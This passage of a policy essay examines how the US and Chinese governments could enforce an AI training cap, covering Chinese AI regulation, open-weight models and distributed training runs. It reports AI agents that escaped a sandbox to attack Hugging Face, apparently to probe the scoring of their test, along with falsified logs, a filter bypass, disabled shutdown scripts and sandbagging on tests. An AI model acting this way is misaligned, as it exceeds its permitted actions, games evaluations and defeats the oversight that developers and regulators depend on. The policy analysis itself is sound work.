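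Democrats alone cannot pass such a law over the president's objection. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 if every member votes. But a president who had signed an agreement with China and wanted to carry it out would not veto the law needed to do so. He would be working with a Congress that already wants to regulate AI, so a statute may be easier to get than the present stalemate suggests.

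### The break-in at Hugging Face

All these powers depend on companies being able to carry out an order. In July 2026 OpenAI found that it did not fully control its own systems. It had been testing how well AI agents could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

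The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If officials had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it had attacked anyone, the company could have denied it in good faith. No reporting law would have enabled officials to learn the answer from OpenAI before 20 July.

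State law might not have required a report even then. California's 2025 law, as passed, counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have covered the falsified logs, but a company's lawyers could have disputed that.

The Medicare intrusion in June went unnoticed for even longer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began to hack outside systems. If the report is right, the company had information that could have led a competent inspector to the problem.

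How much this matters depends on what a government has promised. A cap on training is fairly safe from this kind of failure, because agents cannot easily start a 100-day run on tens of thousands of chips without someone noticing that the chips are in use, but a promise that American AI systems will not break into foreign networks has no such protection. The first layer of the White House accord commits companies to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, which OpenAI had failed to do about eleven weeks before it signed. Falsified logs are a problem for either promise, because an inspector who relies on a company's records has to assume that the company's software has not altered them.

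### Companies that stopped their own training

After the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

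On September 20th, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks, according to Reuters.

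These pauses weaken the claim that nobody can stop AI development once it is under way. At least two of the leading developers interrupted valuable work and stayed in business, so a government with the legal power to order a pause could expect a company to be able to comply. But the pauses were limited. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing the pause, and it decided itself when its safeguards were good enough. Outsiders could not verify what the companies had stopped.

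Competition affects how long a company is willing to wait. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A government order that covered every American developer would remove the worry about losing to another American company, but not to a Chinese one.

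The companies could try to pause together, but competitors who agree to slow their work may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reported that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials would have to approve the agreement and supervise the meetings, so the companies could not get this protection without the government's help.

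## China and its AI companies

The Chinese Communist Party has more ways to punish or redirect a company than an American president has, and it has used them on some of the country's richest firms. But the government's control over companies is less complete than many foreigners believe. Private investors own most of the leading Chinese AI developers, and China's binding AI rules apply mainly to services for the public. The rules do not cover large training runs that a company keeps to itself, which are what an agreement would most need to control.

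### Licences, shareholdings and travel bans

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which chatbots the public may use. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion and file details of its algorithm. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the regulator approved it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing. Under a technical document for these assessments, companies should write at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those they sample. The questions mostly concern content, such as challenges to socialist values, so a model can pass without being tested on whether it can break into computers.

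Party committees work inside the companies. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any firm with three or more party members, and China's company law requires the firm to support it. In April 2018 the media regulator ordered ByteDance, which owns TikTok, to close a popular joke app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen party work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Because the order came from a regulator, the committee's job was apparently to help the company carry out policy.

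The state can also buy influence cheaply. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes "golden shares", holdings of about 1% that carry special rights such as a veto over important decisions. In 2021 a company backed by the CAC's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Such a director would probably hear about a new data centre costing billions of yuan, but might not hear what the company trains there.

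The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. There is no public record of the security services using it on an AI developer, but this is weak evidence that they haven't, because the law also requires people to keep such work secret. Officers could probably use the law to demand a laboratory's data or a copy of its model, but it does not limit what a company may train.

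Officials have also restricted travel by AI staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, according to other reports that spring.

The government combined a travel ban with a review of a foreign takeover in the case of Manus, a legally Singaporean company that makes AI agents. Its Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for more than $2 billion. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export and investment rules. In March, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state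 planning agency, prohibited the takeover and told the parties to cancel it.

Chinese officials also tell companies which foreign chips to buy. In September 2025 the CAC instructed firms including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Some of the firms had planned to buy tens of thousands. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the following month that his company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, though American restrictions were partly responsible. This intervention came closer to controlling training than any of the government's others, because it affected which chips companies could use for it.

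### The campaign of 2020 and 2021

The best evidence for Beijing's power is its campaign against large technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, from selling shares worth more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. Ma had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). That July the government banned companies from making a profit on tutoring in core school subjects. TAL Education lost most of its business, although the science ministry had named it a national AI champion two years earlier.

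No American president could have done all of this in nine months. None of the companies went to court or refused to comply.

The CAC reportedly urged Didi, a taxi-hailing company, to postpone its New York share listing until the company had reviewed its data security, but Didi listed on 30 June 2021 anyway. Within days the regulator had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores, and a year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan. Didi had apparently treated the government's request as advice. An AI developer might make the same mistake about an unwritten limit on training, and Beijing would punish it only after the model had been trained.

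The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation tends to swing between neglect and severity. Lower officials are reluctant to act against important companies until the leadership signals that it wants action, and then they compete to show zeal. The campaign frightened investors, and the government softened its tone in 2022 as the economy slowed. In February 2025, Xi Jinping met a group of entrepreneurs that included Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. On Zhang's account, a company could have several permissive years before a crackdown, which is enough time for developers to release several generations of AI models.

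### Rules for services, not for training

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that most obligations depend mainly on whether a company offers a public service. Once it does, regulators can examine how it trained the model, including the data, the labels people attached to the data, and the algorithms.

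| What a company does | What the Interim Measures require |
|---|---|
| Offers a chatbot to the Chinese public | Assessment and filing if it could influence opinion, with inspection of training data and algorithms |
| Offers a service only to customers abroad | Nothing |
| Publishes a model's parameters for download | Unclear, because publication alone may not count as a service |
| Trains a very large model and uses it only in-house | Nothing |

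A company could therefore train a model with 10²⁶ operations, use it to write code or design its successor, and have no duty under these measures to tell anyone. If the company later turned the model into a chatbot, the regulator would learn about the training only months after it had ended.

Other Chinese rules do apply to research. Trial measures on the ethics of science and technology, in force since December 2023, require companies that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a review committee. For some projects, such as highly autonomous decision systems in situations that endanger health or safety, outside experts must review the committee's decision. A large training run might qualify, but the company itself makes the first judgement, and the measures contain no threshold for computing power.

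The Cyberspace Administration of China might not need a written rule to stop a training run. If it could tell Alibaba to cancel chip orders, it could presumably also tell the company to switch off a cluster. But it would first have to know what the cluster was doing, and no Chinese regulation requires a developer to report the size of a training run before it starts.

### Framework 3.0

Chinese officials know about the dangers that arise during development. On 14 September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee, published a new version of its guidance on AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It wrote the text with research institutes and companies under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the framework's preface, the committee warns that models have begun to improve themselves and that their progress might escape human prediction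 and control.

The committee lists several kinds of behaviour that would worry an arms inspector, including a model acquiring permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving its evaluators or hiding what it can do. One box describes reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. The last case resembles OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, though the box names no company. Chinese models can do similar things. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

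These warnings are guidance, so a company that ignored them would not break the law. Zhao pointed out that the framework advises developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to watch.

However, Chinese guidance can become more binding over time. The document with the 2,000 test questions was also technical guidance from TC260, and companies followed it because they wanted the CAC's approval. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* describes the framework as shaping first national standards, then industry rules, and finally company practice. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies asked developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

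That standard would still leave large training runs unregulated unless it covered models before release. The drafters seem to be focused elsewhere. OhmyNews reported that Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law who has explained how the committee wrote the framework, says the new version concentrates on agents and robots because their actions extend beyond computers into the physical world. The framework also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. An American negotiator who proposed a limit on computing power for safety would therefore face officials whose own safety guidance treats a chip shortage as a danger.

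### Private owners and minority stakes

Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek with money from his own hedge fund. Private investors, including Alibaba and Tencent, financed Moonshot. MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) have sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Zhao noted that dependence on investors who want growth gives a company a reason to release products faster, although high computing costs can also force it to postpone training. The owners of these companies would lose money if a cap delayed the next model, much like the owners of American laboratories.

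Cheng and Lim examined 15 companies that the science ministry had named national AI champions between 2017 and 2019. The state owned an average of 6.17% of each company. Ten had no state shareholder, and Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker that was 41.6% state-owned, accounted for almost half of the average. China Mobile, a state company, holds a stake in the speech technology firm iFlytek and has a representative on its board, but promised not to increase the stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

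Cheng and Lim conclude from this and other evidence that the state acts mainly as a minority investor, a source of subsidies and a customer. Local officials more often pay AI companies to follow national goals than order them to, and they enforce some rules loosely in new fields to leave room for experiments. Companies also help write the rules. When the state buys AI systems, it often restricts what the suppliers may do with government data.

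The ownership figures probably understate the state's presence. Cheng and Lim generally counted shares in each group's parent company, so a golden share in a subsidiary of Alibaba or Tencent does not appear. Their list is also several years old and leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot. Zhipu and StepFun, two of the newer developers, have taken money from state investment funds.

Ownership is a poor measure of state power over companies in China. The state stopped Ant Group's share sale without owning the company. Cheng and Lim cite earlier research on the country's 100 largest private companies, which found that only five had a founder or controlling owner with no formal ties to the party or state. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, and Baidu's, Robin Li, have both held seats in national political bodies. Such ties make founders attentive to what the leadership wants and also give them a chance to argue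 for lighter rules.

Some Chinese academics would like companies to have a larger role. In *Experimentalist Governance*, Xu proposes that the government coordinate while companies take the lead and can escape liability in some circumstances. The proposal is not evidence of how officials behave today, but it resembles the practice that Cheng and Lim describe. Framework 3.0 likewise calls for supervised trials in which companies are allowed to make mistakes and correct them.

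*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that states and AI companies often make each other stronger, so they should not be described as rivals in a contest that only one can win. This argument fits China well. Beijing wants its developers to catch up with the American ones, so it usually interferes to help them or to keep their technology in the country, and it has little experience of asking them to build less.

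### Cities that pay for training

A cap would depend on local officials, because they approve building land, supervise companies and see local electricity use. They also compete to attract AI firms. In December 2024 Shenzhen announced vouchers worth up to 500 million yuan a year to help companies pay for computing to train models. Zhipu raised money from state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within about a month in early 2025, and each city hoped for jobs and offices in return.

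A mayor who had funded a training run would be reluctant to tell Beijing that it was too large. China has had this problem with pollution. For years, local governments protected factories that broke national rules, because the factories paid taxes and employed people. The central government can change such behaviour because it controls officials' promotions, and the tutoring ban took effect quickly across the country. But a training run inside a data centre is harder to detect than an open tutoring school, which parents and teachers could see.

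### Chips that nobody wants to count

Chinese companies' use of smuggled chips does not by itself show that they disobey the Chinese government. Smuggling Nvidia's best processors breaks American export law, which Beijing does not recognise as binding on Chinese buyers. The purchases would show defiance of Beijing only if Chinese officials had forbidden them and intended the ban to be obeyed.

DeepSeek's experience with Huawei is better evidence of limited control. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training kept failing for technical reasons, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model.

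In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. If that is true, DeepSeek has good reason to keep those chips out of any record that American investigators might obtain. Other companies with diverted chips have the same motive. A Chinese regulator counting the country's computing power would therefore receive false declarations from some of the companies it most needed to watch.

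### The accusation of copying

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The technique is common and often legitimate, but the agencies objected to its use on American models without permission, through resellers that hid who the customers were.

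The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of how these companies built their models. Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek had released the first versions of both by January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but their dates would still be wrong. These errors do not refute the accusation, but they are a reason for caution about the parts outsiders cannot check.

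The advisory mentions the Chinese government's role twice, saying the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". American intelligence agencies normally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. If the advisory follows that scale, it leaves at least a 20% chance that Beijing did not know.

"Awareness" means somebody in the government knew what the companies were doing. The agencies did not specify in either place which officials knew, when they found out or how much they understood. They also did not claim there that Beijing had ordered the copying, paid for it or approved it. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* noted that the agencies had not said outright that the companies had Beijing's approval, although readers might infer it. Knowledge alone would fall well short of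 the instructions or control that international law requires before a company's conduct counts as the state's.

The claim is unsurprising for 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation early in the year, and a White House official repeated the charge in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Any Chinese official who followed the news knew of the allegation by then. The claim matters more for 2024 and 2025, when officials would have needed some view of what was happening inside the companies to know.

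China's commerce ministry answered the next day. In the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, it called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It added that American companies distil Chinese models too, that some American terms of use are unfair, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry did not address whether officials had known and did not promise to investigate.

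Bonn had denied having evidence about Rabta, whereas the Chinese ministry defended distillation itself. A government that sees nothing wrong with distillation has no reason to stop it, so the episode provides little evidence about whether Beijing could stop it. China also broke no pledge, since no agreement between the two countries forbids distillation. The accusation would be much better evidence about Chinese promises if Beijing had first agreed to prevent distillation.

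### Why ignorance is hard to plead

Foreign observers readily treat what China's government knows about as its policy. CyberScoop reported that, according to the advisory, the scale of the copying showed that distillation was a critical part of China's "AI industrial policy". But in the corresponding passage, the agencies had called distillation the core of the companies' own model development.

Beijing has a reputation for controlling companies. A government that can undo an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one seems able to stop six domestic developers from using illicit accounts, so outsiders conclude that it consented if it knew about the accounts and did nothing. They may also suspect that it knew, because the party has members inside the companies and state funds own shares in some of them.

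If American intelligence found a training run in Hangzhou that broke a cap both countries had agreed to, the Chinese government might truthfully answer that the company had hidden it. American officials would probably not believe this, and the admission would embarrass the Communist Party, which tells Chinese citizens that it leads everything in the country. Chinese officials might therefore prefer to deny the run or say nothing, which would make an involuntary defection look voluntary.

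A Hangzhou official might have known about the run and kept quiet. The central government would then be truly unaware of it, but this would not be a legal defence, because a city government is part of the state. Beijing would not necessarily learn of the run through state shareholdings either. A state fund with 1% of a subsidiary would probably know even less than West German ministers knew about Salzgitter.

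The channel for AI incidents that China and the United States announced in September could help here. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that such a mechanism does not require the two sides to trust each other first and could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Beijing could use it to report a company's breach before the Americans found it, which would be far more convincing than an explanation afterwards. But Beijing would depend on companies for the facts, and the article noted that they are missing from the talks.

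China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said it mattered that the dialogue had a "green light from the top in China". The leadership's approval would matter even more for a cap, because Chinese regulators act most firmly when they know what their superiors want. Xi could then have the rules written quickly, as China's early regulations on chemicals suggest. Similar rules for AI would require developers to report training runs above a fixed size and data centres to confirm the figures. If the CAC also published how many reports it received and which companies it had punished for false ones, a rival could begin to judge whether the regulator was checking them.

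## Open-weight models and distributed training: developers no government can answer for

Chinese regulators could not take back a model that DeepSeek had already published, even if they learned of every large training run in Hangzhou. A government's pledge after an open-weight release can therefore cover only later versions. Distributed training uses computers in many places, joined by ordinary internet links, to train one model. The computers may belong to dozens of owners in several countries, and no government can see or control the whole run. Distributed runs are still small, but they have been growing faster than frontier training.

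### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its score, which combines many tests, the average gap was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

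Governments worry most about hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models. On short tasks, the better one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched those released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. The two institutes used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened.

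Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. OpenAI and Google have published smaller models and kept their best ones closed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding and agent work that companies pay Anthropic for (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). But in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

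If the US government promised to keep models with a certain hacking skill from the public, it could probably enforce this against American companies, as it did with Mythos 5 in June. But if the gap between American and Chinese models stayed the same, a Chinese company could publish a model with the same skill within about half a year. A limit on access would therefore need both governments, because a single release allowed by either one could defeat it.

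### What a government can still control

Before a release, the developer is an identifiable company, and its government can forbid it to publish the model. Neither the United States nor China has a clear rule for doing so. China's Interim Measures might not cover publishing a model's parameters, and American export rules generally exempt information that its owner has published. An American ban could also conflict with the First Amendment, since some American courts have treated computer code as speech.

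The US government faced a similar problem with encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad even though American rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, while people in other countries continued to use the program, and dropped the case in 1996 without charges.

After a model's weights are released, a government can still order a platform such as Hugging Face to remove the files, or tell cloud providers not to run the model for customers. These measures work best against large-scale use, because serving millions of people takes thousands of chips and a cloud provider would notice. They do little against a small group, because a model with a trillion parameters can fit on one server. Stored at four bits per parameter, it takes up about 500 gigabytes, which is less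 than the combined memory of eight H100 chips.

The developer loses control too. AISI noted that a company can monitor a closed model for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model, but permanently gives up these options when it publishes the parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the refusals hardly slowed the testers.

A government could promise that, from a fixed date, no company under its jurisdiction will publish a model that scores above an agreed level on an agreed test. A rival government could check this promise more easily than a cap on training, because it could download and test a published model without asking for access. However, by the time the rival found a breach, people around the world could have copied the model.

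### The case for openness

Open-weight models have benefits that a treaty could destroy. AISI lists privacy among them, since a hospital or ministry can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to their needs, and no company can change it or switch it off. Outside researchers can also study the parameters directly to look for faults the developer missed or did not mention. Some of AISI's own safety research depends on this access.

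Cost matters most to poorer countries. At the prices AISI used, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. A university in Kenya or Bolivia could afford many more experiments at the lower price. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June could also have kept using an open model on their own servers.

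The US and Chinese governments both say they support openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models and leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. Three days later, China published a plan for global AI governance that calls for cross-border open-source communities and more help for developing countries. Each government also hopes that programmers worldwide will build on its country's models. A pledge to restrict releases would require each to abandon part of a policy it has advertised.

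Most of these benefits come from models that are not especially dangerous, so the parties could keep most of them by restricting only models above a high level of hacking or biological skill. Supporters of openness can reply that skills that are exceptional today will be ordinary in a year or two, and that a permanent ban would then cover most useful models. Delaying publication might be a better compromise. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with open models. If defenders need a year and the gap is six months, governments could require developers to wait another six months before publishing.

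### Training across many owners

Large companies also train models across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketched a run spread over a dozen data centres thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates such company runs from projects in which volunteers or small firms pool their computers over the internet. A project with many owners is harder to govern than a run on sites owned by one company, whose government still knows whom to inspect and whom to order to stop.

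Covenant-72B is the largest completed public run of this kind whose computing can be estimated. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Up to 20 participants at a time each kept a full copy of the model on at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each trained its copy on its own share of the text for about 20 minutes, then uploaded a compressed record of the changes. A validator program scored the uploads and chose which to use, and all participants applied the average of the chosen changes before starting again. The exchange took about 70 seconds. A blockchain network, Bittensor, coordinated the work and rewarded participants. At least 70 took part in total, but the organisers cannot give an exact number because the blockchain identifiers they counted can change owners.

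The finished model performed about as well as one that Meta released in 2023. If each of the 20 participants had only the minimum of eight chips, their combined computing power was less than a single foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies under the American remote access rule.

The table estimates the computing in five public runs as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
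|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (2026) | Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

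Orion-100B has the most parameters but used only about 1/700 as much computing as Covenant. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it a demonstration and says his company stopped training after about two days because of the cost. All the chips were in the United States, so a single government could have stopped the training. INTELLECT-1, by contrast, was trained on computers in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*.

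The formula does not suit INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project in which more than 800 machines helped improve an existing model through reinforcement learning. Most of the work was generating trial answers, which takes less communication than training a model from scratch. Responsibility for INTELLECT-2 is also hard to assign to one country, because an American company organised it but started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The American government could have stopped the organiser, but the Chinese government could not withdraw QwQ-32B after its release.

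### What holds these runs back

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computing in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4. But Epoch's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest distributed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch doubts they will do so this decade.

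The main technical limit on distributed training is bandwidth. Chips in a normal training run exchange updates several times a second, over connections hundreds or thousands of times faster than a home internet line. Epoch calculated that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 over typical home connections would take 5,000 years by the ordinary method. Distributed projects exchange updates less often and compress them to need less bandwidth, but this reduces quality. Epoch roughly extrapolates that a run across 10,000 locations would need six times as much computing as a normal one to reach the same result.

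Organisers also have to find enough people with suitable machines and keep them involved. Cruz estimated that a Covenant participant's equipment cost about $50 an hour, which excludes most hobbyists. Pluralis-8B was open to more people. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines contributed over 40 days, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and that machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as a data centre, but its model was small.

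Plans in this field are often much larger than the results. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), Covenant AI left the Bittensor network in April 2026 after a quarrel over who controlled the network, and its successors announced a trillion-parameter model for May. BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain developers, so it has an interest in the subject. In August the network released an 8.6-billion-parameter model, as Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* shows. Participants had competed to improve the latest version with whatever data and hardware they liked, so nobody can say how much total computing the model took.

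Distributed projects would matter for a treaty once they reached its cap, which may stay fixed for years, even if they never caught up with the frontier. If runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, one would reach 10²⁵ operations in the spring of 2027 and 10²⁶ around the end of that year. Growth may already have slowed, since Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B were both smaller runs than Covenant-72B. Epoch estimates that a network as powerful as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, at its peak could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could manage 3 × 10²⁷, but its members would need a financial reward similar to Bitcoin's.

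### Who would receive the order to stop

Today's distributed training projects are easier to stop than their descriptions suggest. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company, and a court could order it to close those accounts. Pluralis runs a program that admits each new machine and assigns its work. A government with authority over either company could at least interrupt the training run that depends on it.

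An interruption might not last. BlockEden.xyz reported that after Covenant AI left, participants restarted its projects from published code without a central operator. Removing individual participants would disrupt training even less. In the Covenant run, an average of 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator used about 17 of them, so others could quickly replace anyone who dropped out. If the British police had seized the machines of two participants in London, the run would probably have continued almost without interruption.

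Pluralis also divides its model so that no participant holds all the parameters. Inspectors who found one machine could not tell from the part it held what the complete model could do, and deleting that part would not destroy the model.

### High and low thresholds

One response is to set a high threshold and accept that small projects will go unregulated. The FRONTIER Act and several state laws start at 10²⁶ operations, which exempts universities, start-ups and all known distributed training runs. A high threshold also keeps the number of regulated companies small enough for officials to know each one well.

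The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI, proposes almost the opposite. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals that specify a cap on total training, and the caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

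The table shows what a lower threshold would mean for 12 developers. Five organised the distributed runs above, and Epoch has estimated the computing used for at least one model from each of the other seven: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The cost is based on H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation.

| Threshold (operations) | Example | Cost of renting chips for such a run | Developers above it |
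|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | FRONTIER Act | $140 million | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | $14 million | 4 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's ban | $1.4 million | 7 |
| 10²² | MIRI's monitoring | $14,000 | 11 |

These counts are minimums, because many companies do not disclose their computing and Google is missing. They also greatly understate the growth at the bottom of the table. Perhaps a few dozen organisations would spend $140 million on a training run, but thousands of university departments and small firms could afford $14,000. Promising to watch all of them would be a far larger commitment than promising to watch half a dozen laboratories.

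However, the cap of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable open models. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is also below the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. It scored about the same as Grok 4, which may have taken almost 100 times as many operations. US agencies allege that Moonshot has trained models partly on answers from American models. If it did so for Kimi K2.5, the estimate leaves out the computing that went into those American models. To control the best open models, the parties would have to lower the cap substantially or regulate the models' release separately.

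MIRI's monitoring threshold would have covered four of the five distributed runs, but its ban would have covered none of them. Covenant-72B was about half the size of the smallest run the ban would forbid. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. That limit matters for projects like INTELLECT-2, which start from a model someone else published.

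### Registering chips and regulating participants

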